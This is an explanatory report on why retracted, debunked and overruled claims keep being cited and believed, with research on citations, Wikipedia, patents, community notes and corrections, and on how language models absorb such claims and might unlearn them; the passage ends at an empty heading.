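# Why retracted and debunked claims keep circulating, and whether they can be removed from language models

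## What are retraction and debunking, and what does a model know?

Journals retract papers, new evidence disproves medical advice, and higher courts overrule earlier decisions, but people often go on repeating the claims. In *Retracted, but still cited*, Thornhill (2026) found that about a third of the dated citations to retracted papers came after the retraction. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from huge collections of text that contain the withdrawn claims and sometimes the notices that withdrew them. Whether such a claim can be removed from a model depends partly on engineering and partly on what is wrong with the claim, since "retracted", "false" and "overruled" mean different things. This report uses *discredited claim* to cover all three.

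### How journals withdraw a paper

A *retraction* is a journal's formal withdrawal of a published paper. The paper no longer counts as support for its claims, though the retraction doesn't always show that those claims are false. In *Scientific Misconduct*, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) recommends that journals keep a retracted article public, mark it as retracted in the abstract, the full text and the PDF, and link it to a notice explaining the reason. Ideally the authors sign the notice, but the editor can issue it alone if they are unwilling or unable to sign.

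The traditional grounds for retraction are serious error, fraud (invented data, doctored images), plagiarism, and breaches of research ethics, such as experiments on patients who never consented. Corrupted peer review is now more common than any of these. *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, an article on the news site Retraction Watch, quotes the 2025 rules of the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals and publishers. The grounds in those rules include fake reviewers, citation manipulation and the use of paper mills, businesses that produce fraudulent manuscripts and sell places on the author list. Journals should also retract a paper under these rules when nobody can verify who wrote it.

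RetractBASE's *2025 insights*, the annual report of an open database of retracted work since 2000, attributes 16.6% of its records to fake peer review, 10.9% to manipulated data or images, 6.8% to plagiarism, 2% to ethical issues and 1.9% to flawed methods. Misconduct accounts for a larger share in recent data. *Learning from Retractions to Drive Prevention Strategies* (2026), by the publisher MDPI, sorts the retractions of 2025 by their most serious fault and attributes 43% to compromised peer review or paper mills, 23% to citation abuses and 15% to image or data manipulation. Many notices list several faults, so the shares depend somewhat on who does the sorting.

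If a paper's reviews were forged, nobody independent checked it, which is a good reason to stop relying on it but a poor reason to believe the opposite of what it claims. *Linking citation and retraction data reveals the demographics of scientific retractions* (Baas, 2025) cautions that a retraction doesn't always mean somebody cheated. *Corrections and Retractions*, a summary of a November 2026 report by the National Academies, the main scientific advisory body in the United States, recommends that editors assess a paper's reliability separately from any investigation into whether its authors committed misconduct.

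A *correction* is milder than a retraction because it repairs a specific error without withdrawing the paper. The National Academies' *Statement on Publication of New Report* (2026) describes a small repair of this kind to the new report. Staff paused the report's release because some references gave the wrong first names for authors. The cited works were real and supported the text, so the conclusions did not change, and the report came out five days late.

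An *expression of concern* is a warning that an editor attaches to a paper while its status is in doubt. Under the COPE rules that Retraction Watch quotes, an editor should publish one when the concerns are "substantial and credible" but there is too little information to decide on a correction or retraction, or when resolving them will take several months. The journal may later clear, correct or retract the paper. If the concerns are never resolved, the warning can stay permanently.

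RetractBASE counted 6,844 retraction notices issued in 2025, 18.5% fewer than in 2024. The number of papers retracted that year is probably higher, because databases take time to index notices and one notice can cover several papers. For one journal on fuzzy systems, RetractBASE holds 1,293 retracted articles but only 515 notices. Mass retractions also make the yearly totals fluctuate. Retraction Watch told Congress in April 2026 that the spike around 2023 came from 11,000 papers that the publisher Wiley retracted after buying another publisher, Hindawi. By that spring, Retraction Watch's own database held more than 64,000 retractions.

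Retracted papers are still a very small share of the whole literature. *Retraction data are still useless* (2026), a blog post from the University of Regensburg, gives a current rate of around 0.2% of articles and compares it with estimates that 40% to over 80% of unretracted papers are unreliable. The upper figures depend heavily on what counts as unreliable. Even a much lower figure would mean that most unreliable papers carry no retraction notice, so a list of every retraction would still be a very incomplete list of false claims.

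### Withdrawn, false and overruled

A *debunked claim* is one that later evidence has shown to be false, whether or not its source was retracted. Many debunked claims never had a source that a journal could retract, and others come from papers that have not been retracted. A claim from a retracted paper can also still be true.

Plagiarism is the clearest example of how a paper can be retracted without weakening the evidence for its claims. Retraction Watch's *‘Shameless cheating’* (2026) recounts how a student asked Jane Medwell in June 2026 whether she knew about a second version of her 2007 paper on handwriting. She didn't, and when she read it, she found text nearly identical to hers under a different name. If a journal retracted the copy, its claims would lose that source but still be as well supported as they were in 2007.

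In October 2026, *Annals of Internal Medicine* retracted a paper on a trial of Long COVID treatments because it had not reported the dosing of metformin, one of the drugs tested. Retraction Watch's *Journal retracts, republishes paper on Long COVID treatment trial* (2026) notes that the journal published a new version the same day, though one researcher thought it still left questions open. The original paper's positive finding was that a different drug, the antidepressant fluvoxamine, reduced fatigue. Someone who took "retracted" to mean "false" would have rejected that finding because of a missing detail about metformin.

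Law is different again, because a statement can be correct when written and become wrong later. Until June 24, 2022, a lawyer who wrote that the US Constitution protects a right to abortion was stating the law correctly. On that day the Supreme Court overruled *Roe v. Wade*, and the same sentence became a misstatement. The old opinion is still in the law reports, unchanged, but it is no longer binding, so the lawyer's sentence now needs a date to be accurate.

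### Dropping a belief and replacing it

Philosophers and logicians have a theory for this, belief revision, which studies how a rational agent should change its beliefs when its information changes. The standard version is AGM, after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It represents what an agent believes as a set of sentences *K* that already contains all its own logical consequences, and it separates two operations:

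- *Contraction*, written *K* ÷ *p*, gives up the belief *p*. Afterwards *p* is not in the set, and its negation need not be there either. The agent may simply have no view.
- *Revision*, written *K* \* *p*, takes in *p* and gives up whatever conflicts with it, so that the result stays consistent.

The Levi identity connects revision and contraction: *K* \* *p* = (*K* ÷ ¬*p*) + *p*. Revising by *p* means first contracting by its negation, then adding *p* and drawing the consequences. So replacing a belief includes dropping the old one, which can also be done without a replacement.

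Contraction can require giving up more than the belief being removed. Suppose someone believes that a drug reduces fatigue because they believe that a trial found this and that whatever the trial found is true. Those two beliefs together imply that the drug works, so the person must also give up at least one of them, and logic alone does not determine which.

AGM also doesn't record *why* the agent holds each belief. Truth maintenance systems, which the computer scientist Jon Doyle described in 1979, store every belief with its justifications. When one justification is removed, the belief stays if another still supports it. This is closest to what a retraction calls for, which is to remove one support for a claim and drop the claim only if nothing else supports it. Debunking calls for revision, because there is now evidence for the opposite. An overruled decision also calls for revision,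 with the old rule kept as a fact about the past.

Language models can mishandle a retraction even when all the evidence is in the prompt. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, gave ten models a trivial task. The models had to choose among three candidates with scores, say 7 for A, 9 for B and 5 for C. The rule was to choose the candidate with priority or, if no one had priority, the one with the highest score. B had priority, and every model correctly chose B. Then the experimenters withdrew B's priority and asked again. B was still the right answer because it had the highest score, but in cases like this the models' average accuracy fell to 46.7%. When the scores made another candidate the right choice, average accuracy was 93.1%.

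When a reason for a conclusion was withdrawn, the models tended to treat the conclusion as withdrawn too. Letting them write out a short chain of reasoning raised the 46.7% figure to 74.5%, which is still poor for a task this easy. These were open models of at most 32 billion parameters, well short of today's strongest systems, and the withdrawn statement was in the conversation. A claim that a model absorbed in training differs because the conversation contains no statement to withdraw.

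### What is in a model's weights

A language model is a mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next *token*, which is a word or a piece of one. Its *weights* are the adjustable numbers that determine the output. A small model has billions of weights, and some of the largest have a trillion or more.

Training sets those numbers. Developers start from random values, run text through the model, compare its predictions with the token that actually came next, and nudge the weights in the direction that would have made that token more probable. They repeat this over trillions of tokens. The quantity they are trying to make small is the loss:

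L(θ) = − Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here θ stands for all the weights, xₜ is the token at position t, and the vertical bar means "given the text so far". If the model gives "blood" a probability of 0.2 after the first three words of "Aspirin thins the blood", that token adds about 1.6 to the loss (using natural logarithms). At a probability of 0.9, it adds about 0.1. For the loss to be low across millions of sentences like this one, the weights have to capture a good deal about aspirin.

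The formula has no term for whether a sentence is true, so the model is trained to predict sentences from a fraudulent paper the same way as any other text. This is how false claims get into its weights.

*Parametric knowledge* is what a model can produce from its weights (also called parameters) alone, without looking anything up. Saying that a model "knows" something is loose shorthand for this. A model may answer a question correctly in one wording and fail in another, or state a fact and miss an obvious consequence, so its knowledge is not much like the logicians' tidy set *K*.

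*Fine-tuning* is further training of a model on a smaller set of texts. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that answers questions, and can also use it to teach the model new material. It changes the same weights that the original training produced.

A model's *knowledge cutoff* is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Because retractions come late, a model can learn from a paper but miss its retraction. *NASEM敦促学术期刊更快纠正错误* (文, 2026), a Chinese news report on the National Academies' recommendations, cites Retraction Watch data showing that a retraction typically comes about 2.4 years after publication. On that schedule, a journal would retract a June 2024 paper around November 2026. A model with a cutoff of January 2026 would have learned from the paper, and from a year and a half of articles citing it, with no retraction notice in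 its data. The National Academies want editors to finish most reviews within 12 weeks. That would shorten the delay, but the 12 weeks start only when somebody raises a concern.

An administrator can delete a fact from a database by removing its row, but a model doesn't store a claim in one place. Each training text changes a great many weights by tiny amounts, and each weight contributes to predictions about unrelated things. The changes from one paper are combined in the same numbers with the changes from every other text. They can't simply be subtracted later, because the size and direction of each change depended on the weights at the time, and so on everything the model had already been trained on. The claim will usually have reached the model by other routes as well, through press coverage, reviews and later papers that repeat it without naming the source. The weights also contain no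 list of justifications like those Doyle's systems keep, so there is no record of which other beliefs depended on the paper.

Researchers and developers have four main ways to deal with this problem. *Knowledge editing*, a form of revision, changes a model so that it gives a chosen new answer about a particular fact. *Unlearning* aims at contraction, changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned chosen material. Developers can also filter discredited claims out of the training data, or add texts that correct them, before training or fine-tuning a model. *Retrieval* leaves the model's weights unchanged. The system fetches documents when a user asks a question, and the model answers from them.

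## How often are retracted papers still cited?

About one in 200 biomedical papers published between 2000 and 2023 cites work that a journal had retracted in an earlier year. Mohasel Arjomandi (2026), in *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?*, counted 103,349 such papers in an open citation database. Citations made after a journal has retracted the cited paper are called *post-retraction citations*. Retracted papers are so rare that most authors never have occasion to cite one, which keeps the share low. The retracted papers still collect about two citations each in the second year after the notice.

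The first large counts date from the late 1990s. John Budd and colleagues found 235 retracted papers in MEDLINE, the main index of medical journals, and 2,034 later citations to them. In a subset of 299 citations from core clinical journals, only 19 mentioned the retraction. *Continued use of retracted papers* (Hsiao and Schneider, 2022) reviews this work and adds a much larger study.

They started with 7,813 retracted papers in PubMed, a free search service for biomedical literature, and used a program to find every sentence that cited one of them in about two million open-access articles. They excluded citations from the calendar year of the retraction, because someone who submitted a manuscript in spring could not have known about a notice published that summer. That left 13,252 citing sentences.

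A sentence counted as acknowledging the retraction if it, or one of the five sentences on either side, contained a word such as "retracted" or "withdrawn", or if the article also cited the retraction notice. The authors then read the matches to throw out phrases like "withdrawal symptoms". If an article acknowledged the retraction once, they gave it credit for every sentence citing that paper. Even so, only 722 sentences (5.4%) qualified. A word search can miss an author who called the paper "fraudulent" and left it there, so the true share may be a little higher, but the earlier studies in their review mostly got similar results:

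| Retracted papers | Later citations examined | Share mentioning the retraction |
|---|---|---|
| 235 papers in MEDLINE | 299 | 6.4% |
| 265 papers in MEDLINE | 4,917 | 4.15% |
| 7,813 papers in PubMed | 13,252 | 5.4% |
| One falsified clinical trial | 112 | 4.5% |
| Two Covid-19 papers | 200 | 47.5% |
| Andrew Wakefield's paper on the MMR vaccine and autism, 2011–2018 | 502 | 71.7% |

Authors are more likely to mention a retraction that was in the news, as Wakefield's was, but even then many don't.

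The falsified trial is closer to a typical case. *Retracted scientific paper persists in new citations, study finds* (2021), a university press release, describes a study of it by Jodi Schneider and colleagues. A journal retracted the trial report in 2008, and 11 years later other papers were still citing it in support of a nutritional treatment. The team also found 161 citations to 35 papers that had described the trial's methods or results after the retraction. In 23 of the 161, the citing paper relied on information from the trial without citing the trial itself, so checking its reference list for retracted papers would not reveal the problem.

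### Does a retraction reduce citations?

Citations to almost any paper dwindle eventually, so a fall after a retraction doesn't prove that the retraction caused it. Hsiao and Schneider found that 80% of retracted papers were still attracting citations in 2013, but only 25% in 2020. For unretracted papers with the same publication years and citation counts, the share fell from 60% to 26%. (Part of both falls comes from the definition. A paper counts as still cited only if a citation appears in that year or later, and the data stopped in 2020.)

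A paper's age can also hide the effect of retraction. Annual citations usually rise for a paper's first few years, and a retraction during that time may only slow the rise. *Retracted Citations and Self-citations in Retracted Publications* (Sharma and Khurana, 2025) cites a study by Bolboacă and colleagues in which 30 of 54 retracted radiology papers had more citations after retraction than before. A before-and-after count can't show whether those retractions had no effect or prevented a steeper rise.

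Researchers therefore compare retracted papers with *controls*, unretracted papers that had similar citation records before the retraction. *A Multi-dimensional Investigation of the Effects of Publication Retraction on Scholarly Impact* (2016) used the ten papers from the same journal and date whose earlier citation records were closest. Suppose a paper had 20 citations in the year before its retraction and 8 two years after it, while its controls went from 20 to 16. Age explains the drop to 16, and the retraction explains the further drop to 8, a loss of half the citations the paper could have expected.

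Mohasel Arjomandi made this kind of comparison for 11,788 papers retracted between 2000 and 2021, with controls from the same journal and year. In each of the five years before retraction, the papers received about 1.3 times as many citations as their controls. The ratio fell to 0.66 in the year after retraction and 0.47 the year after that. Citations in that second year were about 64% lower than they would have been if the earlier ratio had held, which is close to the 60% loss that Kühberger and colleagues estimated in a study that Sharma and Khurana cite.

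The size of the citation loss after retraction depends partly on how well known the paper was. Memon, West and O'Connor (2025), in *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?*, matched 5,256 retracted papers with 651,829 controls from the same year, journal and field that had exactly as many citations up to the retraction. Retracted papers with more earlier citations lost more in absolute numbers. Since papers with few citations have few to lose, the researchers also compared percentages. Papers with more than 30 citations lost a larger share than papers with one to eight, but neither group differed significantly from the papers in between.

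Memon and colleagues tested a prediction from a simulation by LaCroix and colleagues, in which people hear about a retraction only if they already believe the claim. News that an obscure finding has been retracted interests few people, so it soon stops spreading. In the model, a late retraction works better than an early one because more people have heard the claim by then and care that it was wrong. Memon and colleagues caution against applying such a simple model directly to real science.

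A 2026 preprint found that retractions and other notices didn't change how often papers were cited. Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don’t change citation rates, new study finds* describes how Hugo Studd, Alison Avenell, Andrew Grey and Mark Bolland tracked citations to 172 clinical trial papers by the Iranian nutrition researcher Zatollah Asemi. In 2019 the group reported all 172 to the journals, alleging unethical conduct, irregular data and results that didn't match the trials' designs. The journals have since retracted 23, attached expressions of concern to 38 and put other notices on 41. The remaining 70 have no notice.

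The preprint also included control articles, which had no notices. Citations to both groups rose steadily, peaked 45 to 65 months after publication and then declined in much the same way. The notices came out 60 months after publication on average, around the time of the peak. Without the control articles, the decline that followed might have been mistaken for an effect of the notices.

Schneider told Retraction Watch that she was not convinced the result would hold more widely. The authors think it would, because the trials appeared in 65 journals from 25 publishers. The much larger matched comparisons suggest otherwise, at least for retractions. Only 23 of the 102 notices on Asemi's papers were retractions, so the analysis could have missed even a fairly large effect. Many of the other notices were easy to miss. The authors explained in a comment under the article that Springer Nature and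 Thieme had posted many editors' notes on the papers' web pages, but the notes had not reached the indexing services. The preprint is therefore better evidence about late, inconspicuous warnings than about retractions in general.

### How authors come to cite a retracted paper

Most authors who cite a retracted paper seem not to know it was retracted. In a 2022 study of anaesthesiology and intensive care, cited by Sharma and Khurana, Cassai and colleagues found that 89% of citing authors were unaware of the retraction.

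Papers often circulate for years before they are retracted. *Can news and social media attention reduce the influence of problematic research?* (2025) reports an average of 918 days from publication to retraction for 15,461 articles, and Mohasel Arjomandi gives a median of about 2.7 years for recent biomedical retractions. Some take far longer. Hsiao and Schneider note that a journal retracted a 1975 paper in 2020. In *Slaying the Undead* (2025), a study of 25,480 retracted articles, Joëts and Mignon call both retracted papers and those awaiting retraction "zombie papers", since both influence research. Until a paper is retracted, people read it, download it and build on it without a notice to warn them.

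When the retraction notice appears, many of those readers have no reason to visit the paper's web page again. The PDFs they downloaded don't change, and a copy on an open-access site may also stay uncorrected unless someone replaces it. Years later, a researcher can write a new article from the saved copy, insert the reference from a personal library and never see the retraction.

An author who does look the paper up may still see no warning, depending on where they look. Hsiao and Schneider describe a check of 150 retracted papers on publishers' websites and in six databases. PubMed and Ovid MEDLINE labelled all 150 as retracted. EBSCO's version of CINAHL, a database for nursing and related fields, labelled none. On the publishers' own sites, 88% of the PDFs had a label and about 74% of the papers had a link to the retraction notice.

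Retraction labels can also get lost between a database and an author's software. A reader who commented on Retraction Watch's article about the Asemi papers had downloaded the records of 47 other retracted papers in bulk from the database Web of Science. The retractions appeared only in the article-type field, and they didn't set off the alert in EndNote, a program many researchers use to manage references.

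Other authors copy the citation from a review or another article's reference list without looking up the paper. The copied citation includes the title, journal and year but not the later retraction notice, and each copy is one more place where the next author can find it. A co-author, peer reviewer or editor could catch the mistake, but only by checking the status of every reference, which software is better suited to do.

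Some researchers cite retracted papers knowingly. Sharma and Khurana cite an estimate that about 18% of authors keep citing their own retracted work, and most of them presumably know it was retracted.

### Criticism and reliance

Researchers can have good reasons to cite a retracted paper. Hsiao and Schneider sorted the 722 sentences that acknowledged a retraction and found 62 that used the paper as an example of problematic science, 40 that described attempts to reproduce it and 35 that explained why the authors had excluded it from an analysis. The largest group, 453 sentences, mentioned the paper as related work. One of these noted the retraction of a study linking a blood marker to patients' response to a lung cancer drug, then added that other evidence supported the same finding. Doyle's truth maintenance systems would also keep a claim that had other support.

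The other 94.6% of sentences are harder to interpret, because an author can criticise a paper without mentioning its retraction. But studies of the wording suggest that criticism is uncommon. In the studies that Hsiao and Schneider review, 119 of 131 citations to retracted psychology papers were positive, as were 475 of 685 citations to retracted dentistry papers. One retracted Covid-19 paper, however, had more negative citations (81) than positive ones (64), with another 69 neutral.

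Hsiao and Schneider also compared where in an article the papers were cited before and after retraction, and found little difference. Most citations whose section they could identify were in the introduction or discussion, and only about 5% of all post-retraction citations were in the methods. A citation in an introduction often supports background that readers are expected to accept, so it can spread a claim even if nothing in the new experiment depends on it. The consequences are more direct when a retracted trial contributes data to a medical review or treatment guideline.

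A reference to a retracted paper is only weak evidence against the article that contains it. Mohasel Arjomandi followed 10.5 million biomedical papers from February 2024 to October 2026. Journals retracted 0.27% of the papers with one reference to retracted work and 0.035% of those with none. Retractions cluster in certain journals, which explains part of the gap, but the odds of retraction were still about three times as high within the same journal and year. Almost none of the papers that cited retracted work were retracted in that period. Reviews made up 70% of the papers with five or more such references, and journals hardly ever retracted these reviews.

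### Wikipedia

Editors can change a Wikipedia page at any time, unlike a published article. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used the edit histories of 900 English-language pages to date 1,181 citations to retracted papers. Editors added 608 of these citations (51.5%) before the paper was retracted, and 237 (20.1%) afterwards without a warning in the text. The remaining 336 mentioned the retraction from the start. Of the 845 citations that needed attention, about 72% therefore predated the retraction.

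By October 2024, Wikipedia editors had removed 464 of the 845 citations of retracted papers and added warnings to 103, leaving 278 uncorrected. The median time to correction was 3.68 years, counted from when a paper was both retracted and cited on the page. That figure depends on Shi and colleagues' strict definition of a correction, which included only removals and warnings in the main text. It excluded the warnings that a program called RetractionBot adds to the reference list, where fewer readers see them. Editors corrected citations sooner when the bot had flagged them.

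The median delay before a citation was corrected was 228 days in the physical sciences, 1,846 days in the health sciences and 2,720 days in the life sciences. Editors also took longer to correct citations of papers with many academic citations, although Memon and colleagues found that these papers lose the most citations in journals. Shi and colleagues suggest that editors may find it harder to challenge a source that looks authoritative.

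In Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds*, Laura Kurek, who studies Wikipedia at the University of Michigan, notes that retracted papers make up less than 0.1% of the 1.6 million scientific papers Wikipedia cites. Haohan Shi replies that the exact figure, 0.034%, is low because retractions are rare everywhere. Data on health research support Shi's reply, since Wikipedia cites 2.2% of retracted papers in that field but only 0.64% of unretracted ones. This may be because striking results attract both Wikipedia editors and people who check the data.

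### Patents

Patents also cite retracted papers, though for a different purpose. Retraction Watch's *Just over 400 U.S. patents contain citations to retracted scientific papers* describes a study by Hana Kim of the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology. Of 136,162 US patents that cited at least one scientific paper, 401 cited a retracted one. In 195 cases, the paper was retracted before the patent application. In the rest, just over half, the retraction came after the application, during the patent office's examination in 92 cases and after the patent was granted in 114.

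Even the 195 aren't necessarily mistakes. Applicants must disclose earlier public work that bears on whether their invention is new, and several readers of the article objected that a retracted paper can still show that someone else published the idea first. Kim examined 39 of the 401 patents closely and found 19 that each relied substantially on the retracted paper it cited. The 39 were chosen partly because other patents cited them often, so the proportion may not hold for the rest.

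The United States has no procedure for retracting a patent. A judge can invalidate one, and the patent office can sometimes attach a certificate of correction, but the original text stays as it was. The legal scholar Janet Freilich and her colleague Soomi Kim used this difference to examine what a retraction notice does. They found cases where the same scientists had published the same information in a journal article and in a patent, and the journal had later retracted the article, so only the article had a retraction notice. In *When authoritative sources hold onto bad data*, written for the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology, Freilich reports that citations to the articles dropped steeply after retraction, while citations to the patents did not drop at all. The comparison isn't perfect, because people cite patents and articles for different reasons.

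## Why do corrections reach fewer people and only partly persuade?

People who read a false news story often never see the correction, just as some authors miss a retraction. Even among those who see it, a correction seldom convinces everyone.

An invented example shows how these two limits combine. Suppose a million people see a false claim and 400,000 of them believe it. A correction later reaches a tenth of the million, including 40,000 believers, and persuades half of those believers. The number of believers falls to 380,000, a drop of only 5% (the 10% reached times the 50% persuaded). There would be 360,000 believers left if the correction had persuaded every believer it reached, and 200,000 if it had reached everyone and persuaded half the believers.

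### Attention to retracted papers

Online attention to a paper usually ends long before a journal retracts it. Peng, Romero and Horvát (2022), in *Dynamics of cross-platform attention to retracted papers*, tracked mentions of 3,851 retracted papers on social media, news sites, blogs and reference sources such as Wikipedia. They matched each retracted paper with five unretracted papers from the same journal that had a similar age, number of authors and author citation record. In the six months after publication, the papers that were later retracted got more attention than the matched papers on all four kinds of platform. The relative difference was larger for news and reference sources, where editors select the content, than for social media and blogs.

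In the two months before retraction, 80.2% of the papers had no mentions. Mentions rose once the retraction came out, but the extra posts were mostly about the retraction itself. Excluding those posts, retracted papers got no more attention than their controls, and the retraction had not made attention fall any faster, since there was hardly any left by then. Citations continue for years, which may be why a retraction can roughly halve them but make so little difference to attention online.

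Peng and colleagues compared retracted papers with other papers, so their results don't show whether a retraction notice gets as much attention as the paper it withdraws. *Media and social media attention to retracted articles according to Altmetric* (Serghiou, Marton and Ioannidis, 2021) compares 3,097 retracted papers with their notices, using a score that combines news and social media mentions. The paper scored higher in 1,056 cases and the notice in 1,016, and the rest were ties. But among the 168 papers that scored above 20, the paper scored higher in 156 cases and the notice in 12. Part of that gap arises because these papers were chosen for their high scores and the notices were not. Still, popular papers are the most likely to affect public belief, and 109 of the 168 had a notice that scored below 20.

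Some of the attention a paper gets after its retraction is also uncritical. Serghiou and colleagues give the example of a study by Brian Wansink and co-authors on branding healthy food in school lunches. It had four uncritical tweets before its retraction and 743 afterwards. All but one of the 743 were retweets of a single sentence suggesting that stickers make children choose fruit over cookies.

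### Who sees both the claim and the correction

*The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) is the best-known evidence that false news spreads faster than true news. The researchers studied about 126,000 retweet chains from 2006 to 2017, all about stories that fact-checkers had rated. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. False stories were 70% more likely to be retweeted, even after the researchers accounted for differences between the users who posted them, such as follower count.

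The true stories in this comparison were separate stories, often on different subjects, rather than corrections of the false ones, so the result doesn't show how far a correction travels. The difference may also be mainly in how many people the stories reached. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) cites a later analysis of the same data, in which false stories reached more people, but true and false stories that reached the same number of people spread in much the same pattern.

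*Reconstruction of the socio-semantic dynamics of political activist Twitter networks*, a study of political Twitter during the 2017 French presidential election, found that false stories averaged 27.3 shares each, while articles debunking them averaged 7.12. The researchers warn that they may have missed many debunking articles in newspapers other than *Le Monde*.

Share counts also can't show whether the people who saw a false claim saw its correction. In *Exposure to untrustworthy websites in the 2016 U.S. election*, Guess, Nyhan and Reifler used the browsing records of 2,525 Americans from October 7 to November 14, 2016, to estimate that 44.3% of American adults visited an untrustworthy news site in that period and 25.3% visited a fact-checking site. But of the 111 people who had read an article that a fact-checker rebutted, only three read the rebuttal. Some of the others may have learned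 that the story was false from television or a social media post, which browsing records would miss.

Surveys give much higher figures than three in 111. *Misinformation, believability, and vaccine acceptance over 40 countries* reports that, on average, fewer than half of the people who had seen an early Covid-19 rumour had also seen its fact-check. But this survey relied on people's memories, and pandemic rumours probably drew more official responses than a typical false election story.

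Ordinary news coverage can bring corrections to many people who never open a fact-check. Lavigne, Fogarty and colleagues, in *Inattention and Differential Exposure*, analysed browsing records from around the 2020 US election, after which Donald Trump falsely claimed that widespread fraud had cost him the presidency. Only 9% of Biden supporters and 4% of Trump supporters opened a fact-check about election fraud, but 54% and 42% opened at least one article that questioned the fraud claims. The main obstacle was lack of interest, as about half of the participants opened no article about election fraud.

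The people who most needed the fact-checks were also less likely to read them. About 3.8% of participants who denied that Biden was the rightful winner had opened one, compared with 7.9% of those who accepted his victory. The invented example assumed that believers and non-believers were equally likely to see the correction. If believers were half as likely to see it, and it still reached 100,000 people, it would persuade 12,500 believers instead of 20,000.

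### Notes that arrive late

Social media companies have tried to make corrections reach more people by attaching them to the claims they correct. On X, formerly Twitter, volunteers can write a *community note* that adds context to a misleading post, and other volunteers rate the note. X displays the note under the post only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. Meta has adopted a similar system.

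Slaughter and colleagues measured what happens to a post after a note appears. They followed 40,078 posts from March to June 2023, all with at least one proposed note. X displayed notes on 6,757 of them. The researchers compared each of these with a weighted combination of posts whose notes X never displayed. They chose the weights so that the combination's likes, reposts, replies and views matched the noted post's until the note appeared.

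In the 48 hours after a note appeared, the noted posts gained 46.1% fewer reposts and 13.5% fewer views than the comparison predicted. Over a post's whole life, the reductions were only 11.6% and 5.5%. The two repost figures imply that about three quarters of the expected reposts had already happened when the note appeared.

More recent measurements show that notes still take many hours. In *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025), the median time to a post's first helpful note was 15.3 hours, and the average was 65.7 hours because some notes took far longer. For health misinformation, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found a median of 10.4 hours before anyone wrote a note and another 7.2 hours before raters reached a verdict. *Asking Grok* (2026) found a median of 21 hours to the first helpful note on posts that users had asked X's chatbot, Grok, to comment on. When one of these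 posts got a helpful note, someone had already asked Grok about it 85.7% of the time, so the chatbot's answer was available to many readers well before the volunteers' verdict.

Most notes never appear. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, counted 857,256 notes written on X between November 2025 and August 2026, of which X published 91,670, or 10.7%. Laprevotte also cites 6% for Meta.

One reason is that X's main scoring formula requires both good ratings and many of them. It starts with how helpful raters found a note, beyond what their usual generosity and political viewpoint would predict. Call the average of this quantity *r* and the number of ratings *k*. The note's score is then approximately

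score = *r* × *k* / (*k* + 9)

and X requires a score of at least 0.40. With 9 ratings, *r* must be about 0.80, but with 90 ratings, 0.44 is enough. This makes it harder for a few allies to push a bad note through, but it also delays good ones. Laprevotte looked at undecided notes that met all the formula's other conditions and found that about a third already had a high enough average and lacked only ratings. Many will never get them. Among the older notes in this group, 44.3% received no further ratings from qualified raters after the first day.

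The shortage of raters is getting worse. According to *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026), users submitted 1.59 times as many notes in the first half of 2026 as in the previous six months, while the number of ratings per note fell by 35%. Some notes also disappear after being displayed. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that this happened to 30.2% of displayed notes, and especially often to notes on health and politics.

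### The warehouse fire

Even people who read and remember a correction may keep using the information it corrected. The psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert demonstrated this in a classic experiment published in 1994. Participants read a series of short messages about a warehouse fire. They learned from an early message that flammable materials, including paint and gas cylinders, had been stored carelessly in a closet. Some later read that the closet had in fact been empty.

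The researchers then asked questions such as what could have caused the explosions. Many participants who had read the correction still mentioned the flammable materials. Psychologists call this the *continued influence effect*. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions* notes in its review of this research that the effect can persist even in people who demonstrably remember the correction, so forgetting can't be the whole explanation.

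Researchers measure the lingering influence of corrected misinformation by comparing three groups: people who read the misinformation and a correction, people who read only the misinformation, and people who read neither. According to *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness*, the corrected group usually relies on the misinformation less than the uncorrected group, but often more than people who never saw it.

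One explanation is that a correction can leave a gap in people's account of what happened. In the fire story, paint and gas in a closet explained the explosions, and learning that the closet was empty left them unexplained. Johnson and Seifert found that participants relied less on the flammable materials when they also read about evidence of arson, which gave them another cause. In the terms of belief revision, people seem to find it easier to replace a belief (revision), as the arson evidence allows, than only to give it up (contraction), as the bare correction requires.

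Most journal retractions are at a disadvantage because they offer nothing to replace the claim they withdraw. Readers of a notice may learn that a trial's data were invented, but not whether the drug works. Someone deciding about the drug may still rely on the retracted finding because it is the only answer they remember.

Some of the influence that remains after a correction may also reflect how strong the original message was. In the first experiment of *Continued influence of misinformation in times of COVID‐19*, corrections reduced the effects of positive and negative misinformation by similar amounts. The negative messages had changed people's attitudes more, so only their influence was still detectable after the correction.

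### How large are the effects?

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, consistently find that corrections work but differ on how much influence the misinformation keeps. They usually express effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary. *Debunking* (Chan et al., 2017) pooled 52 samples with 6,878 participants. Corrections reduced belief in the misinformation by 1.14 to 1.33 standard deviations, a large effect, but the misinformation still had an effect of 0.75 to 1.06 standard deviations after correction.

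Walter and Tukachinsky's 2020 meta-analysis of 32 studies found a much smaller remaining influence, a correlation of 0.05, or roughly 0.1 standard deviations. The two reviews pooled different experiments, and the result evidently depends heavily on the materials and questions used. Walter and Tukachinsky also found that corrections worked less well when people had seen the misinformation several times or when the correction came after a delay, both of which are normal for a retracted paper.

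Corrections of political claims tend to have modest effects. In *Fact-Checking*, another meta-analysis from 2020, Walter and colleagues pooled 30 studies and found that fact-checks improved the accuracy of people's beliefs by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. At that size, the average person who read a fact-check would hold more accurate beliefs than about 61% of those who didn't.

### Repetition

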